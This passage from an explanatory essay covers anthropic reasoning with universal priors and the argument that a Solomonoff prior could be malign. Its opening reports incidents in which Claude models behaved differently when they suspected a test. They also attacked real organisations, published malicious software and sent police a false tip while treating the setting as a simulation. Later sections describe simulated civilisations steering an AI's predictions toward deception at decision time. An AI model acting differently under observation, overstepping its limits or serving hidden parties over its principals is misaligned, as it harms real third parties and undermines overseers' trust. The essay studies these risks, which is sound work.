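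Such judgements are common enough to spoil experiments. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic (its name is unrelated to anthropic capture) ran its Claude Haiku 4.5 model through three extreme invented scenarios. The company declined to give full results because the model had often remarked in all three that they looked like tests, and Anthropic expected that it usually recognised them even when it didn't say so. The software developer Simon Willison quotes this passage from the system card, the safety report published with the model. In February 2026 the news site Upstox reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that this model also reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or under evaluation. That suspicion had a "moderate effect" on its behaviour and generally made it more compliant, but Anthropic did not think this was hiding important problems.

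Anthropic found the same tendency when it told Claude to decide whether a situation was real before acting. Claude misbehaved less when it wrote that it was in a test and more when it wrote that the situation was real. This correlation doesn't prove that Claude's judgement about the setting caused the difference.

The opposite error, mistaking the real world for a simulation, can do direct harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. Their prompts described everything as a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration connected them to the real internet, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. A model has good reason to trust such a prompt at first, because it is usually true. But Claude Mythos 5 continued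 to trust it despite mounting evidence, while publishing a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It took the 2026 calendar date as proof that the environment was staged.

In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had *believed* it was in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation that added a fourth incident, it withdrew this claim as too strong because it rested only on what the model had said. Researchers had shown the same computer outputs one at a time to fresh instances of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise that they came from a real system. They had also edited the evidence to make it clearer that the setting was real, then rerun the model from points in the original record. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had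 interpreted its evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

The other two models the company studied closely behaved differently. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking its surroundings and decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It eventually realised that this was wrong and stopped its attack, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

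A sentence such as "this is a simulation" in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that the model believes it, and may be an excuse for the action rather than its cause. Even a sincere belief would not have been enough to justify what Mythos 5 did. Suppose publishing the package was worth 1 unit if it was only an exercise, but did 1,000 units of harm if the victims were real. An agent that was 99% sure it was in a simulation should still value publishing at 0.99 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, and decide against it.

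Whether a model is in a test and whether its actions affect anyone are also separate questions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and rates their real-world impact as minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of these cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the artificial task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it used a real form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

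## Universal priors as a way to weigh locations

Counting observers gives no answer when there are infinitely many of them, and whoever owns the hardware can change a finite count. A universal prior instead weighs each place an observer might occupy by the length of the computer program that picks it out, with shorter programs giving more weight. These weights have a finite total even in an infinite universe, but they depend on which computer runs the programs.

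### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting sequences of data. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run every possible program, and feed it random bits by tossing a fair coin. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the data x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

The sum covers every program p whose output starts with x, except those that only add unread bits to a shorter program. Coin tosses produce any given 10-bit program about once in a thousand tries and any given 20-bit program about once in a million, so the shortest programs supply most of the sum. The probability that the next bit is b is M(xb) divided by M(x). This is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which programs whose output doesn't match the data drop out and the rest keep their relative weights.

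The method's total error has a simple limit. Let ν be a rival predictor that a k-bit program can run. The coin tosses hit on that program with probability 2^(−k), so M(x) is at least 2^(−k) × ν(x) for any data x. Now charge each predictor log₂(1/p) for every bit, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that actually came next. Over the whole sequence, however long,

loss of M − loss of ν ≤ k.

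If a 1,000-bit program predicts the data perfectly, Solomonoff's method loses at most 1,000 bits in total, so it can give the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland sharpen this result by showing that a rival can outperform the universal predictor only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data.

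No computer can carry out the method, because calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. No computable substitute can match it either. An adversary can run a copy of any computable predictor and always supply the bit it assigns the lower probability. The predictor then incurs a log loss of at least one bit at every step, even though a short program generates the whole sequence.

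Real systems can therefore only approximate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that the most capable AI models roughly do so, and describe work in which researchers trained a neural network on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction.

### Location cost

An agent's data come from one place in the world, so a program that prints them usually has to do two jobs. It has to generate the world and then find the agent's data stream inside it. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives each job its own program, q for the world and s for the observer. Among all pairs that reproduce the data so far, he chooses the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s). In the universal prior, each pair contributes a weight of

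2^(−(world bits + location cost)).

Hutter shows why the second term is necessary with a theory that explains everything. The theory describes an endless string made by writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A few lines of code can generate this string, and every finite string occurs somewhere in it, including a complete digital record of our universe. If only the length of the world program counted, this theory would rank above all of physics. But nobody can predict anything from it without knowing where in the string our record lies, and specifying that takes about as many bits as the record itself.

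Specifying an observer's location in an ordinary universe takes far fewer bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would fill ten pages, or about 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. Ten times as many stars would add only 3.3 bits to the location, so a preference for short programs is no reason to reject a large universe. When astronomers stopped placing the Earth at the centre of the solar system and treated it as one of eight orbiting planets, specifying our location took 3 more bits, but the simpler orbits saved far more.

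Suppose a 500-bit program generates a world with a million observers who all have the same data. Since log₂(1,000,000) is 19.9, an address of about 20 more bits will pick out any one of them. Each observer therefore has a weight of about 2^(−520), and the million together have about 2^(−500). Their total can't be higher, because the weights of the observers in a world never add up to more than the weight of the world itself. SIA has no such limit, and it led the presumptuous philosopher to favour a theory with a trillion times as many observers by a trillion to one. Under the universal prior, each of those observers also needs an address about 40 bits longer, which cancels the advantage of having more observers.

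If the same world contains a trillion observers, of whom a million have the agent's data, an address in the full list takes 40 bits and the matching observers together weigh about 2^(−520). Their weight has fallen by a factor of a million, which is SSA's ratio n(O) / r(O) with the list as the reference class. However, nobody has to choose the list, because the prior sums over every program that finds the agent by any route. Hutter counts this as an advantage of his approach, which samples from all locations, with or without life, and so doesn't need to define an observer.

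The same weighting works in an infinite world if the addresses are self-delimiting, meaning that the computer can tell where each one ends. One such code is the number in binary, preceded by one zero for each digit after the first, so 5 (101 in binary) becomes 00101.

| Locations | Bits for each | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
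| 4 to 7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The weights in the last column add up to 1 even if the table continues forever. Location 1,000,000 now takes 39 bits instead of 20, because the code has to leave room for infinitely many others, and all the locations beyond roughly the first million have a combined weight of one in a million. An agent can therefore divide its credence among infinitely many locations without a cutoff. SSA's penalty on a long human future also stops growing at some point, because a birth rank of sixty billion takes the same number of bits to write however many people come later.

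### UDASSA

On an internet mailing list, Wei Dai proposed using the universal prior for anthropic reasoning, and Hal Finney developed the idea. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano seems to have arrived at it independently in 2011. The name UDASSA combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption". In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) calls the first part his account of what exists and the second, roughly, his account of what we can know. He says he is more confident in the first.

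Hutter assumes a world that exists independently of any observer. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* instead treats conscious beings as patterns of information. Each momentary experience corresponds to a string of bits, and its weight is the probability that a universal computer with random input prints that string. A program may generate a whole world in order to print the string, but only because doing so keeps the program short. The weights are "absolute" in that they apply to each moment separately, with no rule about which moment follows which. Someone about to be copied therefore can't use them directly to find the chance of becoming the copy.

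UDASSA's answer to Sleeping Beauty depends on how the program specifies a waking. Specifying heads or tails takes one bit. If the program must also specify Monday or Tuesday, that takes another bit, so each of the three possible wakings takes two bits and heads gets probability 1/3. But there is only one waking after heads, so a program could specify "the waking" without the day, using one bit fewer. Heads then has a weight of 1/2 and each of the two wakings after tails has a weight of 1/4, so heads gets probability 1/2. The universal prior includes both kinds of program, in proportions that depend on the computer.

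Some of the idea's supporters came to doubt it because of a different problem. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, discusses Dai's question of whether an oracle for the halting problem could exist, meaning a device that can always tell whether a program will stop. No program can do this, so the universal prior gives such devices a probability of zero. Finney takes the challenge to be that nobody should adopt the prior unless they are absolutely certain that such devices can't exist. By the time of *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) had moved away from the view. He warned that an AI built with the prior would always believe that nothing uncomputable exists, whatever evidence it saw. Setting the prior for a cosmology at exactly zero is the same mistake, because no evidence could then raise it.

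### Induction instead of counting

Counting observers does the most damage in a universe full of Boltzmann brains. On Carroll's figures, a long-lived universe contains about e^(10¹²²) fluctuated observers, and pointing directly at one of them takes about 1.4 × 10¹²² bits, compared with 111 for an ordinary person on Earth. The fluctuated observers are so numerous that their combined weight could still be large, but most of them have nothing like the agent's data.

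A much shorter program can reach a matching fluctuation by finding the ordinary observer, reading off her state at some moment, and then searching the distant future for a fluctuation in the same state. The program needs her full address, instructions for the search, and enough bits to specify the moment. For an observer with a trillion bits of data, specifying a typical moment takes about 40 bits. She should therefore think it at least a trillion times more likely that her life will continue than that it will dissolve into noise at that moment. This holds however many further fluctuations the universe contains, because the search stops at the first match.

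The physicist Markus Müller bases a theory of what exists, which he calls algorithmic idealism, on the idea that induction takes priority over counting. He debates it with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen in *Realism about the external world*, an adversarial collaboration (a paper written jointly by opponents). The theory treats an observer at a given moment as a "self state", a pattern that includes her memories and everything else about her condition, conscious or not. In the simplest version, self states are finite strings of bits. The theory doesn't assume an external world. Its law applies directly to self states and gives the chance of passing from state x to state y as the probability that universal induction would assign to y given x.

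Müller's theory derives a world as a theorem. Take any computable world W, and let K be the length of the shortest program that simulates it and tracks the agent's place in it. With probability at least 2^(−K), the agent's chances of having each possible next experience converge to those that W implies, as if the agent lived in W. So an agent should expect to find itself in what looks like a simple, lawful world. If the agent sees something happen to a friend whose state is complex enough, the friend will almost certainly experience it too. The theory allows exceptions, which Müller calls probabilistic zombies, and he thinks they may include some simulated people and some Boltzmann brains.

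On Müller's view, an ordinary observer and a Boltzmann brain may contain the same self state, just as the fingers of either hand may represent the number five. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which of them one really is, because nobody is either. One can still ask whether one's next experience will be of ordinary life or of disintegration, and ordinary life is far more probable because it continues the existing pattern. He concludes that cosmologists can't reject a theory on the grounds that it predicts too many Boltzmann brains.

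Ebtekar and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that an agent without a bias towards simplicity would reason like a Boltzmann brain even in a universe without Boltzmann brains. They make the argument four times, giving the agent more each time.

They begin with an agent that knows nothing and considers every possible sequence of observations equally likely. Whatever it has seen, every continuation remains equally likely, and nearly all continuations are noise, so it should expect any pattern it has seen to end immediately.

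Next they give the agent the laws of physics "as if by divine inspiration", because Wolpert and his colleagues had objected that a Boltzmann brain couldn't have learned them. They leave the agent with no preference among the possible states of the universe, and its resulting belief matches the heat death, the state of maximum entropy. Entropy can't fall as the laws run forward, so the belief never changes.

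The agent then gains the power to choose any laws that obey the second law of thermodynamics. It might try to learn about its surroundings by copying them into memory. Suppose the memory and the surroundings each hold one bit, so there are four equally likely combinations. Copying the surroundings over the memory's old contents would turn four possible states into two and lower the entropy, which the second law forbids. The agent could copy into a memory it knew was blank without lowering the entropy, but its prior gives it no reason to think that any part of the universe is blank. Any permitted operation leaves the four combinations equally likely.

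Finally, the agent gets one gigabyte of memory whose contents it knows, much of it blank. It can now make measurements, but the entropy of its beliefs can never be more than a gigabyte below that of the heat death. In physical units this is less than 10⁻¹³ joules per kelvin, too little for the agent to be confident of any large-scale order that could do useful work. The agent can't infer a great deal about a planet from a small amount of data, as people routinely do, because it always assumes the least order consistent with its measurements.

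These cases establish that an agent needs some bias before it sees any data. They are weaker as a reply to Carroll, whose cosmologist already has one. She accepts a theory with simple laws and an orderly big bang, and treats possibilities as equally likely only when she asks which of the observers with her data she is. A reply to Carroll must also show that the bias towards simplicity should apply to locations. Hutter's approach does apply it to them, because it measures the length of a single program that specifies both the world and the observer's location. But a cosmologist who accepts Elga's principle has a reason to treat worlds and locations differently.

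### McQueen's objections

McQueen is a realist who thinks observers live in an external physical world, and he asks what Müller's probabilities are probabilities *of*. The theory gives the chance that someone in state x will next be in state y, which seems to require a self that moves from x to y. McQueen considers two accounts of the self from the philosopher Derek Parfit and argues that neither fits.

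On the ego theory, a self exists in addition to its states and jumps from one to the next. McQueen imagines talking to a relative who, by bad luck, passes into the state of a disintegrating Boltzmann brain. He would still see her chatting as usual, but it would be unclear who, if anyone, he was talking to. He also considers a patient whose brain hemispheres are moved into two separate bodies. The theory gives the patient roughly a 50% chance of becoming each resulting person, so a self that jumps to one body would leave the other without a self. A definite number of selves would also bring back the counting that the theory was meant to avoid.

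On the bundle theory, a self is only a series of states with enough continuity between them. McQueen thinks this continuity depends on a physical world, since a person's states belong together because they occur in one body over time. Algorithmic idealism has no such body. Someone reading this sentence has a self state, and there are other self states of reading the next sentence, rereading the last, and throwing the page away. All of them exist and have some probability of coming next, so nothing in the states themselves makes one particular series a person.

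Müller replies that the theory doesn't need selves. Physicists use quantum probabilities successfully while still disagreeing about what they mean. His probabilities tell a person what to expect, given a complete description of her present state. He imagines that someone copies Alice, then copies each copy, and so on for n rounds, producing 2^n conscious people who all remember being Alice. At the start, she has a definite chance of ending up as any one of them, though no outside observer could ever find a fact about which one she became. Some of the copies will see such unlikely results that they reject the theory, but Alice shouldn't expect to be one of those.

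McQueen's other objection concerns Boltzmann brains. In one of Müller's examples, an insect is about to crawl off a table. Its nervous system contains information about the edge even if the insect isn't aware of it, so a fall is likely given its full self state. McQueen argues that a Boltzmann brain's state should likewise contain traces of the chaos around it, at least in its outer layers. The theory would then give a high probability to the brain disintegrating next. Müller could define the self state so that it leaves out these traces, but this would be ad hoc.

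Müller accepts that disintegration would be likely if the brain contained the traces, but answers that a random fluctuation contains almost none. Entropy is highest when the parts of a system carry no information about one another, so in the vast majority of fluctuated brains neither the conscious nor the unconscious part carries information about the surroundings. What happens next is then unrelated to the brain's state, and universal induction gives it little probability.

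This answer describes typical Boltzmann brains well, but it relies on what most of them are like, and their numbers aren't supposed to matter in this theory. Someone who knows only the conscious part of her state has to decide what the rest probably contains. To be consistent, the theory should use program lengths for this too, but it doesn't yet include a way to do so.

The two agreed that this point remains open, since no agent can inspect its whole self state and the theory must explain how to predict from the part the agent can inspect. They also agreed that the meaning of the probabilities needs more work. Anyone can repeat and check the experiments that support quantum theory, whereas most of Müller's distinctive predictions are private ones about what a person will experience.

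### Conspicuous places and thick wires

An infinite set of places can share a finite total weight only if the shares are unequal, and a universal prior gives larger shares to places that are easier to describe. Suppose an agent's owners send a million and one identical copies of it to different star systems, one of them beside the largest black hole in the galaxy. If that landmark makes the copy's location take 20 fewer bits to describe than the others, its weight is about equal to those of the other million combined. Before looking out, each copy should then be about 50% confident that it will see the black hole, although only one of them will.

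Someone who knew how the copies reasoned could take money from them. If two copies are in rooms 1 and 2, with weights 1/2 and 1/8 from the table of addresses, each is 80% confident of being in room 1. Both will accept a bet that pays $1 in room 1 and costs $3 in room 2, because each expects to gain $0.20 (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3). But the copy in room 1 wins $1 and the copy in room 2 loses $3, so together they lose $2 every time.

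A defender can answer that real addresses aren't room numbers. A program that finds one server among all the matter in the universe is long, and adapting it to find the next server in the rack might barely change its length. Two nearby copies would then have nearly equal weights, and large inequalities would appear only among enormous numbers of copies or around exceptional landmarks. This is a plausible guess about the shortest programs, but no one can compute which those are.

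Hardware raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a simulation runs on a circuit two atoms thick, which an engineer could slice into two working circuits, each one atom thick. If an address points to particular atoms, it can point to either layer of the thick circuit, so the simulation on it has twice as many addresses as one on a thin circuit, and twice the weight. Slicing the circuit does not change the total weight. This is attractive because nobody has to say when during the slicing one mind becomes two. It also resembles the way quantum measure stays constant when a system branches, for which Yudkowsky could find no counterpart among programs.

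The drawback is that the thickness of a computer's wires now matters in its own right. Someone who wanted a simulation to have a million times the original's weight could run it once, on wires a million times as thick, instead of making a million copies. A simulated person who went by these weights would be indifferent between moving to hardware half as thick and taking a 50% risk that the operator would switch her off. Few people would be indifferent, and some supporters avoid this conclusion by interpreting the weights as a measure of how much they care about each observer.

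The thickness of a machine's wires matters much less if the address is a program that finds the machine and follows it through time. Such a program is about the same length whether the wires are thick or thin, and the weight divides only when the machine itself divides. How much thickness matters therefore depends on which kind of address is shorter on the chosen computer.

### Whether the choice of machine repeats the cutoff problem

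Hutter's justification for weighting universes by program length also involves a cutoff. He assumes that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program of up to L bits, then lets L grow. Extra bits that the computer never reads don't change what a program does, so a universe whose shortest program has l bits turns up about 2^(L−l) times. A universe whose shortest program has 500 bits therefore turns up about 2²⁰, or a million, times as often as one whose shortest program has 520 bits, for any L large enough to include both.

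The youngness paradox has the same structure. The number of programs doubles with every extra bit, so most programs lie close to the boundary, as most regions did. The ratio between two universes depends on the choice of computer, as it depended on the choice of clock in cosmology, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another.

However, the disagreement between two universal computers is limited, unlike the disagreement between two clocks. If one universal computer can imitate another after reading an interpreter of c bits, it gives every string of data at least 2^(−c) times the weight that the other gives it. Müller contrasts this with two theories of a coin, one that it is fair and one that it is very slightly biased, whose predictions for a run of heads differ by a factor that grows without limit as the run gets longer. If c is 1,000, a thousand bits of evidence,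 about as much as a sentence or two of text, can outweigh the difference between the computers, whereas overcoming the proper-time cutoff takes around 10⁶⁰ bits.

A similar limit protects an agent that starts with a bad measure. According to LessWrong's *UDASSA*, the universal prior can do worse than another rule for sampling observers only by a factor that depends on how complicated the other rule is. So if a 1,000-bit program can apply a well-behaved measure, the prior includes that measure with a weight of about 2^(−1000). An agent whose computer happened to favour the proper-time cutoff would abandon it after measuring the temperature of the sky once. This improves on choosing a single measure, and nobody has to know the right measure beforehand.

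But the limit can be too large to help. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge a result that, for data of any fixed length, one can choose a universal computer that gives the prior any desired shape. An agent that has to act on a finite record could therefore have a legitimate universal prior and still expect almost anything.

Evidence also can't correct a preference that it never tests. Neither SSA nor SIA gave an answer for the endless line of jackets, all red after tails and one in a million red after heads. The weights from the table give a woman in red an answer, but it depends on where the red jackets start. If person 1 has the first red jacket after heads, her credence in tails is only 2/3. If person 1,000,000 has the first one, the odds on tails are more than 300 billion to one. The density of red jackets is the same in both cases and suggests odds of a million to one. A program that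 searches for red jackets instead of counting along the line would give yet another answer. As with Guth's two lists of the integers, the result depends on the order, and the woman can't learn from her jacket which order is correct.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose to settle the choice by giving the universal computer access to all the data and programming languages available to the reasoner, so that a program counts as short if it is short given those resources. This makes sense for prediction, since nobody can use information they don't have. They note that for an AI system, the engineer in effect decides what those resources are. Two engineers who gave their systems the same data but different software libraries could therefore build agents that disagree about which of two identical rooms they are in.

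Müller accepts as predictions only claims that hold for every universal computer. These include the claim that an observer with a long, orderly past should expect that order to continue, but not a probability of being in room 1.

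## The argument that a universal prior can be manipulated from within

A universal prior gives some weight to every program that reproduces an agent's data. Some of those programs simulate whole worlds, whose inhabitants might care what the agent does next. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants could use their own world to feed the agent false predictions, and that they would probably control much of the prior whenever someone relied on it for an important decision. Researchers call a prior malign if it gives substantial weight to hypotheses in which agents with their own goals steer the predictions. In Matolcsi's story, simulators influenced an oracle by running huge numbers of copies of it, but here they can do so with a short program.

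### The argument in five premises

Suppose a government feeds the footage from one camera into a universal predictor and acts on its forecasts of what the camera will record next. The intended hypothesis is a program that generates our universe, finds the camera in it and prints what the camera records. A malign hypothesis is a program that generates a different universe, where a civilisation works out what our camera has recorded and writes it in the place from which the program takes its output. The footage so far can't distinguish between these programs. Christiano's argument has five premises:

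1. Short programs produce worlds with intelligent life. Simple physical laws take little code, and evolution needs no further instructions.
2. Some of the inhabitants want influence in other worlds. They discover that their own physics is simple and infer that their behaviour affects the universal prior, and therefore the decisions of anyone who uses it.
3. They can control a simple output channel. The program needs a rule for reading bits out of the world, such as checking one spot at fixed intervals. The inhabitants can work out which rules are simplest and write their message wherever those rules look.
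4. They predict well until an important decision. They study other worlds to learn who relies on the prior and what data those people have. They supply accurate predictions, so that their program keeps its weight, and then a false one when it matters.
5. Their program is about as short as the intended one, or shorter.

If all five are true, the forecast at the moment of decision depends largely on what the civilisation wants the government to do.

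The fifth premise is the surprising one, because the malign program reaches our camera by way of another universe. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates how a detour can be shorter by imagining a programming language in which one has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and add one command that runs it. The intended hypothesis has a similar handicap, because it has to pick out a particular camera in the language of fundamental physics, which is awkward. The malign program can leave it to the civilisation to find the camera.

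### What the civilisation saves and what it costs

The civilisation doesn't know which data stream its program will have to match, so it has to divide its effort among many targets. Its advantage is that it can ignore every stream that nobody will use for anything important. Let s be the fraction of the ordinary programs' weight that falls on important data, and let c be the number of bits needed to specify the civilisation, its output channel and its decision to interfere. If the civilisation copies the ordinary distribution but leaves out the unimportant data, then for any important stream

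(weight of malign programs) / (weight of ordinary programs) = 2^(−c) / s.

If one part in a quadrillion of the weight falls on important data, leaving out the rest saves about 50 bits. The malign programs then outweigh the ordinary ones only if c is below 50. Reluctance to interfere adds little to c. If only one civilisation in a thousand would attempt the project, c rises by about 10 bits.

Xu tried to estimate both sides, though all his figures are guesses. For the civilisation's world he used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. People who compete to write the shortest code have fitted the rule into 6 bytes in one programming language and 96 in another. Xu took the lower figure and added 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a reading rule, for a total of about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. His boldest guess is that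 some starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square leads to intelligent life. The small patterns he cites as reference points only grow forever or copy themselves.

For the other side, Xu guesses that it takes at least a megabyte of information to establish that someone is using this particular version of the prior to make an important decision. If we treat that as the malign programs' saving, it is 8 million bits, which easily outweighs the 128 bits for his 16-byte world. He also gives a narrower estimate, in which perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits the civilisation, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Those factors save only 30 to 40 bits, which is less than the 128. The two estimates needn't agree, because the narrower one leaves out the information needed to find anyone who uses the prior at all, but it is hard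 to draw a conclusion when the saving might be 30 bits or 8 million.

### Cohen's harmless competitor

Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, objected in an exchange with Christiano that a program can concentrate on important data without containing a civilisation. It could scan possible worlds for data that decision-makers rely on and print those data, weighted by the universal prior. This program would have the same 1/s advantage as the malign one, but would contain no one who wants to deceive. The advantage cancels when we compare the two programs, so only their penalties matter. Cohen estimated these in bits and gave ranges for where he thought his guesses would probably end up after another hour of thought.

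| What the program has to specify | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The civilisation guesses which output it controls | 40 | 18–150 |
| It decides to reproduce important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| It decides to deceive at the right moment | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Malign program, total** | **96** | |
| **Harmless program, total** | **30** | **18–100** |

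If these guesses are right, the harmless program is 66 bits shorter, so the prior gives it about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as much weight and the civilisation has almost no influence.

The largest and least certain penalty comes from the output channel. Nothing inside a simulated world reveals how the program reads its output, so the inhabitants can't work it out, however intelligent they are. Cohen imagined a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing. If the inhabitants considered all 3⁸⁰ combinations equally likely, guessing the right one would carry a penalty of 127 bits.

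Christiano answered that the camera is at least as hard to find. If our physics were the Game of Life, the footage would be stored as the magnetisation of a speck of hard disk moving rapidly across the grid, and few simple reading rules would pick it out. A civilisation that wants a program to read its message could encode it somewhere far more conspicuous, such as in the highest-energy events in its universe or in clumps of matter the size of stars, and could use many such channels at once.

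He therefore proposed replacing the first three rows of the table with one item, a program that scans many worlds for messages civilisations have left for it. Cohen's harmless program scans for important predictions instead. Christiano thinks a message is much easier to describe, while Cohen's first impression was that the two descriptions were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The malign program still has Cohen's 20-bit penalty for the last two decisions, equivalent to assuming that one civilisation in a million would try. On these figures the harmless program is still ahead, by 5 to 12 bits. But Christiano finds one in a million surprisingly low. If one civilisation in a thousand would try, the penalty falls to 10 bits, and a message that is 15 bits easier to describe puts the malign program ahead by 5.

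The result therefore depends on how much shorter a program describing a deliberate message is than one describing an important prediction. Nobody has written either program, and a difference of 10 bits, little more than one typed character, can change the result.

### What every predictor knows and the prior leaves out

Wyeth (2025) says in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that he used to reject the argument for a different reason. He thought that if the universal prior weighs evidence correctly and gives a high probability to being in a simulation, anyone who reasons well should agree with it. The simulators would really be part of the agent's situation, so calling their influence an attack would be a mistake.

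Wyeth changed his mind after other researchers at a conference convinced him that the universal prior ignores the fact that its users are part of the universe they make predictions about. Their data must therefore come from a place where something can receive and process them, but the prior's programs can just as well read data from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust. When the data come from a camera attached to a computer, the intended hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that, whereas the malign hypothesis needs almost none because the simulators care only about data that reach a decision-maker.

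This accounts for much of the factor 1/s. Suppose one data stream in a trillion reaches a predictor, and one in a thousand of those matters to a decision. The malign programs then save 50 bits relative to ordinary ones. If the prior assumed from the start that the data reach a predictor, they would save only 10. Hutter considered the prior's failure to single out places with observers an advantage, but on Wyeth's account the simulators exploit this.

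Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, makes a similar point in a review of Xu's essay. In her story, wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics, but can't explain why it is itself and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. Being in a simulation would explain this very well, because simulators would choose to simulate whoever was about to decide the world's fate. The being concludes that simulators really summoned it, and serves them instead of the wizards. Kosoy calls an agent Cartesian if its hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs and actions. She thinks the problem threatens any Cartesian agent that prefers simple explanations and is clever enough to estimate what simulators want.

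Wyeth compares the argument to one for the existence of God. Someone who thinks it unlikely that they would be a conscious being rather than a rock might infer that a conscious creator takes a personal interest in them. He now accepts that Solomonoff induction would take such reasoning more seriously than we should, but he still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

Wyeth has doubts because the simulators' success depends on many conditions. Their universe must have simple laws and evolve intelligent life fairly early, since a very late time may take many bits to specify. The civilisation must have spare computing power and care a great deal about other mathematically possible worlds, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. It may also have to coordinate with rival civilisations whose behaviour it can't calculate exactly. For their simulations to include our world without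 enormous effort, our universe must be computable and preferably simple, and our predictor must be able to reason about their universe. None of these conditions is clearly impossible, but each adds to c. If each of six independent obstacles stopped all but one civilisation in a thousand, together they would add about 60 bits.

### A trillion replicas

Wei Dai, whose reply Wyeth quotes at length, argues that simulators can also gain weight by making many copies of our world. Suppose our world, Predictoria, and the simulators' world, Adversaria, have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. Adversaria's civilisation has colonised its universe and built a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria, with hidden machines that can alter crucial events. A program that picks out one replica must specify the laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and the replica's address, while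 one that picks out the real planet must specify the laws, Predictoria's starting conditions and the planet's address. The replica's program doesn't need to describe the replica technology, because that develops as the program runs. If the descriptions of the two sets of starting conditions are about equally long, and so are the addresses, each replica gets about as much weight as the real planet, and all the replicas together get about a trillion times as much.

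This is consistent with the rule that all the places in a world can't together outweigh the world itself, as long as the replicas occupy only a small share of the available addresses. If each universe contains 10²² planets, an address in either one takes about 73 bits. The trillion replicas then occupy one ten-billionth of Adversaria's addresses, a trillion times the real planet's share of Predictoria's. Further replicas stop adding weight once they fill most of the addresses. Dai also assumes that civilisations at our stage fairly often go on to build such replicas.

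Wyeth replies that hypotheses involving the simulators lose weight over time. A hypothesis that they will intervene has to specify when, and few moments can have short descriptions, since only 2,047 descriptions are ten bits or shorter. Each time a specified moment passes without interference, the people of Predictoria can rule out the hypotheses that predicted interference then. Eventually they should learn that they don't live in a replica of this kind. However, the number of bits needed to specify a moment grows very slowly, so Wyeth concedes that fear of interference might affect decisions for many years, especially important ones. Dai adds that the simulators could stop each replica soon after interfering with it and use the freed resources to start another from an untouched copy, so the number of replicas that still matched the real world's history would not fall.

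### Rival simulators, longer programs and the cost of computing

One objection is that if many civilisations interfere for different reasons, their influences might cancel out, and civilisations that foresaw this would not bother to try. Xu answers that a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that one civilisation may dominate. If its program is 10 bits shorter than its nearest rival's, it has 1,024 times the weight. A hundred equally powerful civilisations could also agree that each will act with a probability of 1%, to avoid wasting effort on opposing one another, but this would require a lot of trust between parties who never meet.

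Even if the influences did cancel, the forecast wouldn't become accurate. Suppose the forecast for an event would be 90% without the malign programs, but they hold 99% of the weight. Programs with half of that weight predict that the event is certain, and the rest predict that it is impossible. The combined forecast is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 50%, which keeps almost none of the information in the 90% forecast.

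Another objection is that a program that predicts honestly for a while and then deceives must be longer than one that stays honest. This is true if a programmer writes the switch into the code. But as Xu points out, the malign program contains no such instruction, because its inhabitants choose the strategy themselves. Its only penalty depends on the fraction of civilisations that choose deception, and Cohen guessed that this penalty was 5 bits. He assumed that 31 out of 32 civilisations that tried to control their output would do so to survive, fearing that whoever was running their world would switch it off after a wrong prediction.

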